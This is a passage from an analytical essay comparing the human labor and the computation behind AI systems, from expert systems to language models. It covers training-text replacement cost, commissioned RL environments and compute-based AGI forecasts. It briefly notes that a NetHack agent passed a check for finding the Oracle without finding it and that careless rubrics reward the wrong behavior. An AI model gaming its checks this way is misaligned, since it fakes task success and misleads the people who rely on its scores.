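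## Large language models: the human labor inside the training data

The language models that played NetHack had trained on text that probably included guides to the game. Players wrote those guides for one another, and no AI company paid them. A large language model learns mostly by predicting the next word in trillions of words of text, nearly all of which people wrote. How much expert labor such a model requires therefore depends on whether we count the work of the people who wrote its training text.

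People wrote most of the training text for purposes that had nothing to do with AI, such as selling products or arguing with strangers. AI companies also commission work for training, including labels, demonstrations, grading rubrics and practice environments. Researchers design the network and the training procedure. The companies get most of the existing text for almost nothing, but they pay for the commissioned work and the research.

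### The cost of writing the text

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to hire people to write the training text of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They were arguing that AI companies should pay the people whose text they use, so they kept the estimate low to make it hard to dismiss. They assumed that:

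- writers produce 30 words a minute, a slow typing speed that still leaves almost no time to think;
- writers earn $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries;
- every word costs the same, whether it comes from a physics textbook or an advertisement.

(At that speed, they note, their own paper would have taken about two hours to write. It took considerably longer.)

For a dataset of 5 trillion words, the calculation goes like this:

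5 × 10¹² words ÷ 30 words per minute ≈ 1.67 × 10¹¹ minutes ≈ 2.78 × 10⁹ hours

2.78 × 10⁹ hours × $3.85 per hour ≈ $10.7 billion

This example is realistic, since many recent models were trained on datasets that Kandpal and Raffel value at more than $10 billion. At 2,000 hours a year, the writing represents about 1.4 million person-years of work, or 700 times the labor that went into Cyc.

They then compared the cost of each model's text with the cost of training the model, which covered hardware, electricity and, for a few models, staff salaries. They estimated that the text cost at least ten times as much as the training in every case, and usually no more than 1,000 times as much. The ratio was 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. A cheaper training run raises the ratio even if the text stays the same, so DeepSeek-V3's higher ratio doesn't mean that its text took twenty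 times as much labor as GPT-4's.

At this wage and speed, the estimate is certainly too low for good writing. The same method would put the cost of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, at 40 million words, at $85,560. Its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing, or about 80 cents a word. Five trillion words at that price would cost $4 trillion, though most of the web is not written to an encyclopedia's standard.

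In another respect the estimate is probably too high. It includes the price of every word the developer used, but a developer who had to pay by the word would buy fewer. Kandpal and Raffel cite research in which models trained on the same text four times with little loss of quality. Reusing text this way might alone cut the estimate from $10.7 billion to about $2.7 billion. Careful selection could save more, as it did in Gaines's contact-lens experiments.

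The ratios also compare the cost of the text with that of a single training run, but a laboratory does many runs. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* puts OpenAI's expected spending on training in 2025 at over $9 billion. The 5-trillion-word dataset would cost hundreds of times as much as some individual runs, but only slightly more than OpenAI's training budget for that year.

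### Replacement cost and the price paid

One objection is that the text already exists. An extra copy of a web page costs its author nothing, and the author has usually already received any reward the page would bring. Kandpal and Raffel agree that companies pay little or nothing for most of the text they use. Some publishers and social media sites have sold licenses, but for much less than the replacement cost. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* mentions a forecast of $500 million for acquiring training data in one year, an amount OpenAI expected to fall.

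A builder deciding today whether to write rules or train a network should look at the price paid. That figure excludes the 1.4 million person-years of writing, because the builder wouldn't have to pay for them either way. Replacement cost measures how much labor the learning method would need if nobody had already done the writing, so it is the relevant figure in any field where little of the needed writing exists. For instance, the web has plenty of advice on reconciling accounts in a spreadsheet, but few records of every click an accountant makes while doing it. A company that wants a model to do this work has to pay somebody to produce the examples.

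Kandpal and Raffel also compared the estimated cost of ten companies' datasets with the companies' annual revenue, to see whether they could have afforded to pay for the text they used. The text would have cost eight of the companies more than a tenth of their annual revenue, and three of them more than all of it. Some of these models would therefore probably not exist in their current form without free text.

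Neither figure settles what companies owe the writers. Kandpal and Raffel devote a section to the opposing view, using the example of an engineer who learns something from a blog post, speeds up her company's software and gets promoted. Hardly anyone thinks she owes the blogger a share of her raise. When they wrote, courts were still considering whether training a model is similar enough to this kind of learning for copyright law to allow it.

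If we count free knowledge against language models, we also have to count it against hand-built systems. AutoAscend's developers used a wiki that other players had written, and PUFF's lung specialist had learned from medical schools and textbooks that Feigenbaum's group never paid for. Free text helps learning methods much more, however, because training can use nearly all of it, while programmers can use only the tiny part they have time to turn into code.

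### Hiring experts to write tasks and grade answers

Companies have commissioned more work from people as they train models to carry out tasks as well as write text. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that early work needed only student-level knowledge, while laboratories now recruit professionals, including people from NASA. At Labelbox, which supplies specialists to OpenAI and others, about 20% of contractors earn over $90 an hour, and nearly 10% earn more than $120.

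Much of this work goes into reinforcement-learning environments, in which a model practices a task and receives a score. According to Palazzolo, in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*, AI developers pay startups to build copies of popular applications such as Salesforce and Excel for models to practice on. An environment includes the task, the software that lets the model act, and a rubric for grading the result. An invented example shows how the labor and the computation fit together:

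1. Engineers build a copy of a spreadsheet program and fill it with the budgets of 40 imaginary departments.
2. An accountant writes a task, which is to list the departments that overspent, and a rubric. The model gets one point for the correct list and one for leaving the original figures unchanged.
3. The model attempts the task 100 times, and a program scores each attempt.
4. Training adjusts the model so that the actions in the higher-scoring attempts become more likely.

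If the accountant had demonstrated the task instead, the company would have one example to copy. With the rubric, it has 100 scored attempts and can get 1,000 by paying for more computation. *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* describes reinforcement learning as a way to trade compute for expertise. This is a sales pitch, since it comes from Sequoia Capital's interview with Will Brown and Johannes Hagemann of Prime Intellect, a startup in this business, but it fairly describes what happens within one task.

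The trade works only when some of the 100 attempts succeed and others fail, because the model learns nothing from identical scores. A task that greatly improved one model may therefore be useless for training a better one, and the company has to commission a harder task, probably from a more expensive expert. ForkLog expects top rates to rise to between $150 and $250 an hour within eighteen months.

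Writing a rubric also brings back some of the work of knowledge engineering, because experts have to say what makes an answer good. Michie thought that experts conveyed more by handling cases than by stating rules, and they handle cases when they give demonstrations. A rubric should still be easier to write than an expert system, since PUFF's rules had to produce the diagnosis and a rubric only has to identify a correct one. But a careless rubric can reward the wrong behavior. In NetHack, for example, an agent passed the check for finding the Oracle without finding it.

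SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, says OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. It attributes all of the improvement over 18 months to training after the initial pass over text, and to more computation for reinforcement learning. If that is right, environments contributed more to OpenAI's recent progress than additional web text did. But it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the people who wrote the tasks and how much from the computation used to train on them.

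### Spending on experts and on computation

The public figures for commissioned work are mostly leaked plans. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* reported in September 2025, citing The Information, that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments.

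The figures for computation are better, particularly for Anthropic, which filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the filing that the company used at least $5.93 billion of computation for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of about $11.9 billion. OpenAI's figures for 2030 are only forecasts, and they vary widely. In September 2025 the company expected to spend more than $150 billion on computing from 2025 through 2030, or about $25 billion a year (Fortune, 2025). By February 2026 it was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of infrastructure spending by 2030, which is $120 billion a year over five years (Fortune, 2026).

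| Company and period | Commissioned work | Computation | Commissioned work per dollar of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $1 billion planned | over $9 billion expected, for training | 11 cents |
| Anthropic, one year | $1 billion discussed, for environments only | $11.9 billion, for training, research and internal use | 8 cents |
| OpenAI, 2030 | $8 billion planned | $25–120 billion, including computation for customers | 7–32 cents |

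The last row is little more than a guess, since it compares one year's plan with averages over several years. But computation costs several times as much as commissioned work in every row.

Anthropic spent more on computing than on human labor in 2025, even with research salaries included. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that the company spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure that year, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses. The remaining $5.32 billion covered everything else, including all salaries, marketing and any data it bought. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), citing the Financial Times, puts OpenAI's research and development spending at roughly $19 billion, so $1 billion for experts and environments would be only about a twentieth of it.

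A frontier language model's labor costs are small only in comparison with its computing bill. At an average of $100 an hour, including the suppliers' margin, the billion dollars that OpenAI planned to spend in one year would buy 10 million hours of work, or 5,000 person-years. That is two and a half times the labor that went into Cyc over four decades.

### Brooks and Saba: did the labor just move?

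Rodney Brooks predicted something like this in March 2019, a week after Sutton's essay appeared. He argued in *A Better Lesson* that learning methods had moved human ingenuity to new places without getting rid of it. His main example was the convolutional network, then the standard method for labeling images. Its designers accounted for the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture by having the network apply the same small filters at every position. A network without this design would have to learn that fact from examples, which Brooks thought would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

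He also described a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognize red in different light. Engineers could build that ability into the network, or collect and label enough pictures for the network to learn it. Brooks considered the second option "just as much building knowledge in" as the first. People also had to choose the network's structure and training procedure for most problems, and design special chips to run the result. He concluded that a fair comparison has to include the total cost of a solution.

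The accountants and engineers who now write training environments are good evidence for Brooks's argument. But he didn't measure the labor in hours or dollars, and an hour of work may accomplish far more in its new place than it did in the old one. A few researchers invented convolution, and anyone could then use it to recognize faces, tumors or road signs. A rule about one of Digital's disk drives was useful only to Digital, and only until the company stopped selling the drive.

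A reader who commented on Brooks's post thought that Brooks and Sutton were both right, and suggested encoding knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out correct ones. Convolution does this reasonably well. A list of spam phrases does it badly, since legitimate messages sometimes contain those phrases and spammers can avoid them. This difference may explain why built-in knowledge only sometimes holds a system back, as Sutton says it does.

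A 2026 essay on Econlib, an economics site, updates Brooks's point for language models. It says human insight now goes into steering learning systems instead of encoding intelligence directly, and concludes that labor and computing equipment remain complements. This can be true even if compute also substitutes for expertise, because more practice can replace demonstrations within one task, while having more computation makes it worthwhile for a company to commission more tasks. The planned increases in both budgets fit this, although a company whose revenue is growing quickly would probably spend more on both anyway.

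Walid Saba, an AI scientist who worked on conversational software, wrote in *Did We Just Replace the ‘Knowledge Bottleneck’ With a ‘Data Bottleneck’?* that avoiding the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck seemed to have produced no net gain. His evidence was that data scientists, who are expensive, spend more than half their time preparing data, and almost 80% according to some studies. Even after that work, their models can still fail when someone changes a single pixel or character.

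The 80% figure doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it is a share of the work, not an amount. In the first section's invented example, the learned program took one person-year and the hand-built one took ten. If 80% of the learned program's labor went into data, that would be 0.8 person-years, and the builder would still have saved nine. Saba would need to compare the total hours for the same job done both ways, as Quinlan roughly did with his chess endgames. Saba was also writing about ordinary data science, where a team often prepares a separate dataset for each project. For language models, his data bottleneck is most visible where companies have to commission examples because they can't find any.

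### Spreading the labor over many tasks

The best reply to Brooks and Saba is that one language model can serve many purposes, which spreads the human labor across all of them. Lenat had hoped for the same from Cyc, whose common sense was supposed to support countless applications. Unlike Cyc, ChatGPT has attracted a large number of users, more than 900 million a week according to TechSpot.

PUFF and MYCIN provide a rough measure of how many tasks it takes. PUFF needed about 0.4 person-years for one field, and MYCIN about 20. Suppose an AI company buys 5,000 person-years of commissioned work in a year and has 5,300 employees, Anthropic's headcount in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Dividing the labor by 0.4 or 20 gives the number of such expert systems it could have built.

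| Labor counted | Person-years | Systems like PUFF | Systems like MYCIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned work | 5,000 | 12,500 | 250 |
| Commissioned work and all staff | 10,300 | about 26,000 | about 500 |
| Both, plus writing 5 trillion words | 1.4 million | 3.5 million | 70,000 |

People use chatbots for programming, law, medicine, homework and thousands of narrower jobs. A single model could plausibly replace 500 systems like MYCIN, and perhaps 26,000 like PUFF if we count narrow enough jobs, but 3.5 million is much harder to believe. However, the last row attributes to one company the labor behind writing that its competitors also use, and that all of them can reuse for their next models. The second row is probably the fairest comparison of the labor that builders pay for, although it counts every salesperson and lawyer as part of building the model and leaves out work from earlier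 years.

This calculation assumes that using the model in a new field takes no further work. It usually takes some, because the Econlib essay is right that businesses have to test a model in their own field and keep people checking it. If that costs k person-years per field, the model saves labor over PUFF-like systems only when the number of fields, n, satisfies

n × (0.4 − k) > 10,300

The model breaks even at about 34,000 fields when k is 0.1 and 103,000 when k is 0.3. If testing and supervision take as long as building PUFF did, it never breaks even. For a job the size of MYCIN, setup work on this scale hardly matters. General models therefore save the most labor on large jobs, and on small ones that need little checking.

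The same labor costs little per use. If 900 million people each asked one question a week, they would ask 46.8 billion a year, and $1 billion of commissioned work would cost about 2 cents per question. Adding the full $10.7 billion to write the text would raise that to 25 cents, even if the company used the text for only one year. More users would lower both figures. They would not lower the computing cost per question in the same way, because every answer requires new computation. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, more than twice the $1 billion it had discussed spending on environments over a whole year.

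## Whether counting only compute misleads forecasts

Some of the most influential forecasts of advanced AI start from an estimate of how many FLOP training will take. They leave out the human work of building a system, which in the cases so far greatly affected how much computation the builders needed. The table lists those cases, with a rough judgment of how reliable the figures are.

| System and task | Labor | Computation | Performance | How sure |
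|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham's spam filters | Six months of rule-writing, or sorting 8,000 messages | One pass over 8,000 messages for the learned filter | Learned filter missed under 5 spams in 1,000; no overall score for the rules | One man's mailbox |
| PUFF, lung diagnosis | Under 20 weeks of engineering, under 50 hours of an expert | Small, no figure | 90–100% agreement with the expert | Labor good, one hospital |
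| R1, computer orders | Eight months, then years of upkeep | 2.5 minutes of mainframe time per order | 12 errors in its knowledge over 50 orders, then repaired | Building time good, upkeep unknown |
| Quinlan's chess endgames | Months by hand; choosing 49 attributes for the learned version | 34 seconds of mainframe time to learn | Equal accuracy | Computing time good, labor vague |
| Cyc, common sense | About 2,000 person-years | An ordinary laptop | No published score | Company's own figures |
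| Deep Blue, chess | About 20 person-years | 8 × 10¹² instructions a second | Beat Kasparov | Labor is a minimum |
| Stockfish 8, chess | 24–40 person-years | 10¹¹ cycles a second, plus years of test games | Scored 42.5% against AlphaZero | Strength good, labor a guess |
| AlphaZero, chess | 2–13 person-years | 10²² FLOP of training | Scored 57.5% against Stockfish 8 | Strength good, the rest rough |
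| AutoAscend, NetHack | Up to 0.8 person-years | About 0.3 cents a game | Median score 5,300 | Score good, labor a guess |
| KakaoBrain's networks, NetHack | At least six people, hours unknown | About 2,700 GPU-hours | Median below about 1,800 | Computation fair, labor unknown |
| A leading language-model company, one year | About 10,300 person-years, with all staff | About $12 billion | Thousands of kinds of task, no common score | Leaked plans and one filing |

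Computation replaced expert labor most clearly in spam filtering, Quinlan's endgames and judging chess positions. In each case, the learned program was at least as good as the hand-built one, and its builders could easily get labeled examples.

In NetHack, computation failed to replace hand-built knowledge, at least in the amounts anyone tried, and Go had no good hand-written evaluation to replace. The claim that symbolic systems need little computation and learning systems need little labor also doesn't fit Deep Blue, which used a lot of computation, or the language-model companies, which use a lot of labor.

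### How a compute forecast works

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra tried to estimate when somebody could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much training compute this would take with the methods of 2020. She then projected when developers could afford the required compute, based on how fast better algorithms would reduce the requirement, how fast computation would get cheaper, and how much developers would spend.

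Her main formula for the requirement is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the computation the model does per "subjective second", the time in which it does what a person does in one second. Her central figure is 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the human brain.
- P is the number of learned weights, about 3 × 10¹⁴. She got this from F and the usual ratio of computation to weights in existing networks.
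- K × P^α is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of weights.
- H is the effective horizon, roughly how much experience the model needs before it can tell whether it did well. She thought anything from one subjective second to several years was plausible.

The median requirement ranged from about 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons to 10³⁸ for long ones. Even 10³¹ FLOP would give the model 10¹⁵ subjective seconds of experience, or about 32 million years. Cotra combined these estimates with others, such as one based on all the computation animal brains did during evolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her overall result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

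Cotra allowed that transformative AI might come from something other than training a large network. By the time that route is affordable, she wrote, "it is plausible that somebody develops it through that route or any cheaper route." Hand-written programs could be part of a cheaper route, so in her view they are a reason transformative AI might arrive earlier than the model predicts.

A simplified version shows how much an error in the requirement matters. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Suppose that TAI needs 10³⁵ with the methods of that year, so that developers are short by a factor of 10¹². If the computation they can afford, adjusted for better algorithms, grows g-fold each year, they close the gap in

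12 / log₁₀ g years.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the growth Cotra expected at 3.6-fold a year, which would close the gap in about 22 years. (Her median forecast was later, partly because she expected spending growth to slow.) Computation alone grew about that fast, but each FLOP also became three times as effective every year. The combined growth was 10.7-fold a year, which would close the gap in under 12 years.

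A tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the forecast date by only 1.8 years at the slower growth rate and one year at the faster one. Leaving out labor can badly distort a forecast only if labor changes the requirement by several factors of ten or changes the growth rate.

### When cheaper computation looks like a harder task

R1 took 2.5 minutes to configure an order on a mainframe that executed very roughly a million instructions a second. If it configured a million orders in its lifetime, it used about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ instructions. Training GPT-3 took about two billion times as much computation, and GPT-3 would have configured orders badly. Someone who plotted the computation AI systems used by year might conclude that useful tasks need far more of it than people thought in 1980.

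But the rise came from builders changing methods as computation became cheap relative to specialists' time, not from orders getting harder to configure. In the first section's invented example, switching to the learned route multiplies the FLOP by 100,000 without improving the program. A forecaster who mistakes such a rise for growth in what the task needs will overestimate the computation future tasks require and expect AI to manage them later than it will.

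The same mistake can also make a forecast too early. In 1980, a forecaster who noticed how little computation R1 needed, but ignored the work of writing and maintaining its rules, could have concluded that computers were already powerful enough for most expert jobs. They were powerful enough for jobs whose rules somebody could write down, but writing the rules turned out to be the bottleneck.

Cotra largely avoids this problem because she bases her compute requirement on brains and on how networks learn, rather than extrapolating from old programs to new ones. She also recognizes that designs range from "mostly classical programming" to "mostly pure ML" (machine learning), and prefers to start from the compute needed to run a system because it is easier to compare across that range. The mistake is easier to make when drawing a single trend line through the whole history of AI.

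### A requirement depends on the labor behind it

Cotra's formula covers only what a network has to learn. A program written entirely by hand, such as Cyc, R1 or AutoAscend, has no learned weights, so its parameter count P is zero and the formula gives a training requirement of zero. She mentions Deep Blue as a program that did a lot of computation with few learned parameters. Many designs are possible between Deep Blue and a pure network, each with its own training requirement and amount of hand-building.

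Human work also enters the formula through the horizon H, which multiplies everything else. Suppose a model learns to run a business, and its only feedback is the profit at the end of the year. Engineers then design tests that score each minute of its work. If the tests are good, H falls from a year to a minute, and the training requirement falls by a factor of about 500,000. That reduction makes the date in the simplified forecast six to ten years earlier.

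Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, and described strategies researchers might use to shorten it. Much of the rubric-writing that AI companies now pay experts for serves this purpose, and the hand-written NetHack skills had a similar effect. But short-term tests can reward the wrong thing, and for some long projects nobody may know how to write good tests.

If developers buy more of this labor than a forecaster assumed, the forecaster will have overestimated the computation required and predicted too late a date. If training needs labor that developers can't get, the predicted date will be too early, because they will be able to afford the FLOP before they have anything suitable to train on. Cotra similarly thought her model probably overestimated the chance of TAI by about 2025, since datasets or safety testing might hold developers back even if they could pay for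 the computation.

### The researchers inside effective compute

Forecasters usually account for improved methods by multiplying physical computation by an efficiency gain. If a new method needs a tenth of the FLOP to reach the same level, a training run that uses it and takes 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute. This is convenient, but it hides the labor of the researchers who found the method.

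Cotra's forecast went wrong mainly by underestimating how quickly training would become more efficient. Her chief source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained a series of image classifiers. They found that the best one from 2019 needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, a 2012 network, to reach AlexNet's accuracy. The requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for TAI because researchers can't directly optimize the training of something nobody has built yet. By Astral Codex Ten's account, she expected efficiency to grow about 30% a year, and it grew about 200%. She had warned readers that she spent the least time on this part of the model. When John Crox put recent data into a later model built on hers, he got 2030 as the date for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

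Some of the extra progress came from people whose work a count of algorithms would miss. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, argues that better data may account for most of the measured gains. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and examples made for the tasks they care about. One supplier of such data, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. When an expert's examples help a model reach the same level with less training, the expert's work appears in the statistics as an efficiency gain.

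*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* shows how labor can drop out of a forecast completely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses an equation for the efficiency multiplier A:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the computation researchers use for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new improvements get as earlier ones accumulate. The equation has no separate term for researchers. Under steady growth, the growth rate of efficiency, A, is λ/β times that of E, so if experimental computation stops growing, the growth rate of efficiency eventually falls toward zero.

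Now suppose researchers matter separately, and multiply the right-hand side by L^μ, where L is their number. The growth rate of A becomes

(λ × growth of E + μ × growth of L) / β

and efficiency can keep improving as long as laboratories keep hiring. In a period when computation stalls, a forecast without L would then give too late a date. It could also give too early a date. If hiring drove part of the past progress, a forecaster who credits all of it to computation will expect too much from computation once hiring slows. The size of this effect depends on how well research labor can replace experiments, and the available estimates disagree.

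### How fast the requirement is falling

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made one of the more careful recent estimates of efficiency. Most AI tests are useful for only a year or two before models get nearly everything right, which makes long comparisons difficult. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests and fitted a single scale of capability and difficulty, much as chess ratings put players who have never met on one scale. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training FLOP F as

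C = k × ln F + b

where b is higher for better training methods and better data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Llama, Meta's open models, because the models in a generation share the same methods and data. The average was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed to reach a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

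exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The uncertainty is very large. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and Ho and colleagues put the whole range at 1 to 50. Using only the models with the best methods at each date, they estimate 9, with a range of 3 to 40. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. Its estimate also tries to cover reinforcement learning and other training done after pretraining.

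The next table uses the simplified forecast again, with a gap of 10¹² and physical computation growing 3.6-fold a year.

| Yearly fall in FLOP needed | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| 3-fold | 12 |
| 6-fold | 9 |
| 9-fold | 8 |
| 50-fold | 5 |

Uncertainty about efficiency alone spreads the forecast over 17 years. At the slower growth rate, the original requirement would have to be wrong by a factor of at least a billion to have the same effect. None of these estimates separates the contribution of labor to the gains from that of computation. In the equation above, b rises in the same way whether a researcher invents a better network, a contractor writes better examples, or a laboratory runs more experiments.

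Some of the gain may also need very little new labor. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older type of network called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the advantage is over 20,000-fold. If this very long extrapolation is even roughly right, laboratories got much of their yearly "algorithmic progress" by running a few old inventions at a larger scale. In that case, a forecaster who assumed this progress would continue without growth in computation would expect TAI too early.

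### What defenders of compute forecasts can reply

The simplest defense is that these forecasts are about learning methods and don't estimate what the alternatives would cost. A forecast of when developers can afford to train TAI doesn't become wrong because R1 ran on a mainframe. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, went further in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, treating the result as a rough limit on how long TAI might take. If one expensive route becomes affordable by a certain date, a cheaper route can only bring the date forward.

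This answers the complaint about ignoring hand-coding. It is less convincing about the human labor that training requires, because a builder who can pay for the FLOP still can't use a route without the money for examples or people to write them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, doubted the basic premise that enough training of current designs would produce TAI. He expected a new kind of method to make the FLOP estimates irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten concludes that no such change had happened by 2026, and that computation and measurable efficiency gains had driven most of the progress since 2020.

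A second defense is that hand-coding might never have reached the target, however much labor went into it. If so, forecasters had no labor-heavy alternative to include, and the rise in computation reflects both cheaper chips and what general AI needs. Go supports this view, and Cyc supports it less certainly. The defense is weaker for narrow tasks, where R1 and AutoAscend show that a modest amount of labor can do a job with very little computation. It also doesn't cover hybrids such as AlphaZero, which played Go using a search written by programmers, even though programmers could not write a good Go evaluation.

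### McCarthy and Moravec on old computers

Two pioneers disagreed about whether better hand-coding could substitute for faster computers. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, wrote in an online introduction to the field, last revised in 2007, that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough if only people had known how to program them. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had argued since the 1970s that computers were far too slow. He compared the human retina with computer vision programs that did similar work, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and estimated in 1998 that matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. The computers McCarthy meant ran about a million, so the two men's views of the computing power needed differ by a factor of roughly 100 million.

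McCarthy thought the field lacked basic ideas, which person-years don't reliably produce, so he was not saying that a large enough staff could have written the program in 1977. He believed the curve from the first section extended to very small amounts of computation, though nobody knew how to reach that part of it. Moravec thought progress would have to wait for better hardware, and expected human-level machines between 2010 and 2020.

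Events have supported Moravec's forecast, since programs became much more capable as computers approached his figure, but he left out the computation needed for training. Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take almost a century at 10¹⁴ operations a second and about 10 billion years on one of McCarthy's computers. No knowledge of programming could have made learning on that scale possible in 1977.

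The compute needed to learn a skill from examples doesn't refute McCarthy, because it sets no minimum for a program written by someone who fully understands the skill. R1 did useful expert work on the kind of computer he had in mind. But nobody has written a program for such a machine that comes near general intelligence, and until somebody does, his view doesn't help much in predicting when general intelligence will arrive. Cotra's approach extends Moravec's by adding the compute needed for training.

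### Forecasts and measures that count labor

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, counted researchers as well as computation when he estimated the chance of AGI by 2036 in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, for no more money. He deliberately ignored how close AI seemed to be and used only the amount of effort so far and the fact that this effort had not yet succeeded.

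He started from a rule of the mathematician Laplace. After N failures in N attempts, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(N + 2). If each year from 1956 to 2020 was a failed attempt, then N is 64 and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20%. But the rule also implies that the field had a 50% chance of success in its first year, which Davidson thought was absurd. He preferred a first-year chance of 1 in 300. The chance in the next year is then 1/(300 + N), and the chance by 2036 is

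1 − 363/379 ≈ 4%.

Years are a crude measure of effort, so a second version of the forecast defines an attempt by the work done. Epoch AI explains that each attempt in this version is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. If that total doubled by 2036, the field would make about 70 attempts in 16 years. A third version counts increases in the computation used for the largest AI systems.

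| What counts as an attempt | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI is nearly twice as high when the forecast counts computation instead of researchers, because Davidson expected computation to grow faster. A forecaster who believed that AGI depends on research labor would have expected it later than one who looked only at computation. Davidson gave each of the three versions of the forecast a starting weight of 30%, with 10% on AGI being impossible, and arrived at an overall chance of 8%. Each version counts only one input, so the method can't show what happens when extra researchers make up for scarce computation. It also counts work across the whole field and doesn't estimate how many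 person-years a particular system needs.

Davidson later built the Full Takeoff Model, in which the inputs do combine. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that this model and Epoch's GATE kept Cotra's method for setting the requirement, but divided AI research into many tasks that AI gradually takes over. The speed of software improvement depends on the share of tasks automated and the computation available for experiments and for running the AI researchers. According to Astral Codex Ten, adding this feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

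Another way to connect hand-built work with FLOP is to measure how much training it replaces. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) did this for additions to a finished language model, such as tools or better prompts, and called the measure the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with C FLOP performs as well with the addition as a model trained with C′ FLOP does without it, the gain is C′/C.

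| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time computation, as a share of training | Running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | About 9 on some math tests | None | About 10 times |
| Teaching it to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 for facts, math and dates; none for translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Having a second model pick the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a math test | 0.05% | 200 times |
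| Training it on people's examples and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many other tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains exceed 5, and many exceed 20. Davidson and colleagues took the scores from other researchers' papers and have little confidence in any single figure. The gains are also narrower than those from more training, which usually improves a model at nearly everything. A calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic.

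They did not estimate the human labor, so the measure includes the benefit of hand-built additions but not all the resources needed to make them. One of their examples has enough detail for a rough estimate. WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 trained to answer questions with a web browser by imitating 6,209 human demonstrations. Using eight times as many demonstrations improved it more than moving from a model with 13 billion weights to one with 175 billion, which takes about 2.9 × 10²³ more FLOP to train. If the larger set was the full 6,209, the increase was about 5,400 demonstrations. At an assumed quarter of an hour each, that is 0.7 person-years. On these assumptions, one person-year of this work was equivalent to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP of training.

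At the first section's wage of $200,000 a year, the demonstrations would cost about $136,000. The extra training would cost about $400,000 on chips that do 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second and rent for $2 an hour. Labor was therefore the cheaper way to improve this one skill, though computation would become cheaper if its price fell by another two-thirds. The larger model would also be better at many other things, but it would cost about 13 times as much to run per answer.

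## Symbolic programs written by AI

People wrote the rules in most of the symbolic programs described so far, including R1 and AutoAscend. Language models can now write such programs too. The finished program still works by explicit rules and search, but for much of the writing, the builder pays for compute to run the model instead of wages. Intellectual work that AI systems do, such as programming or research, is called AI labor.

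### Planning heuristics

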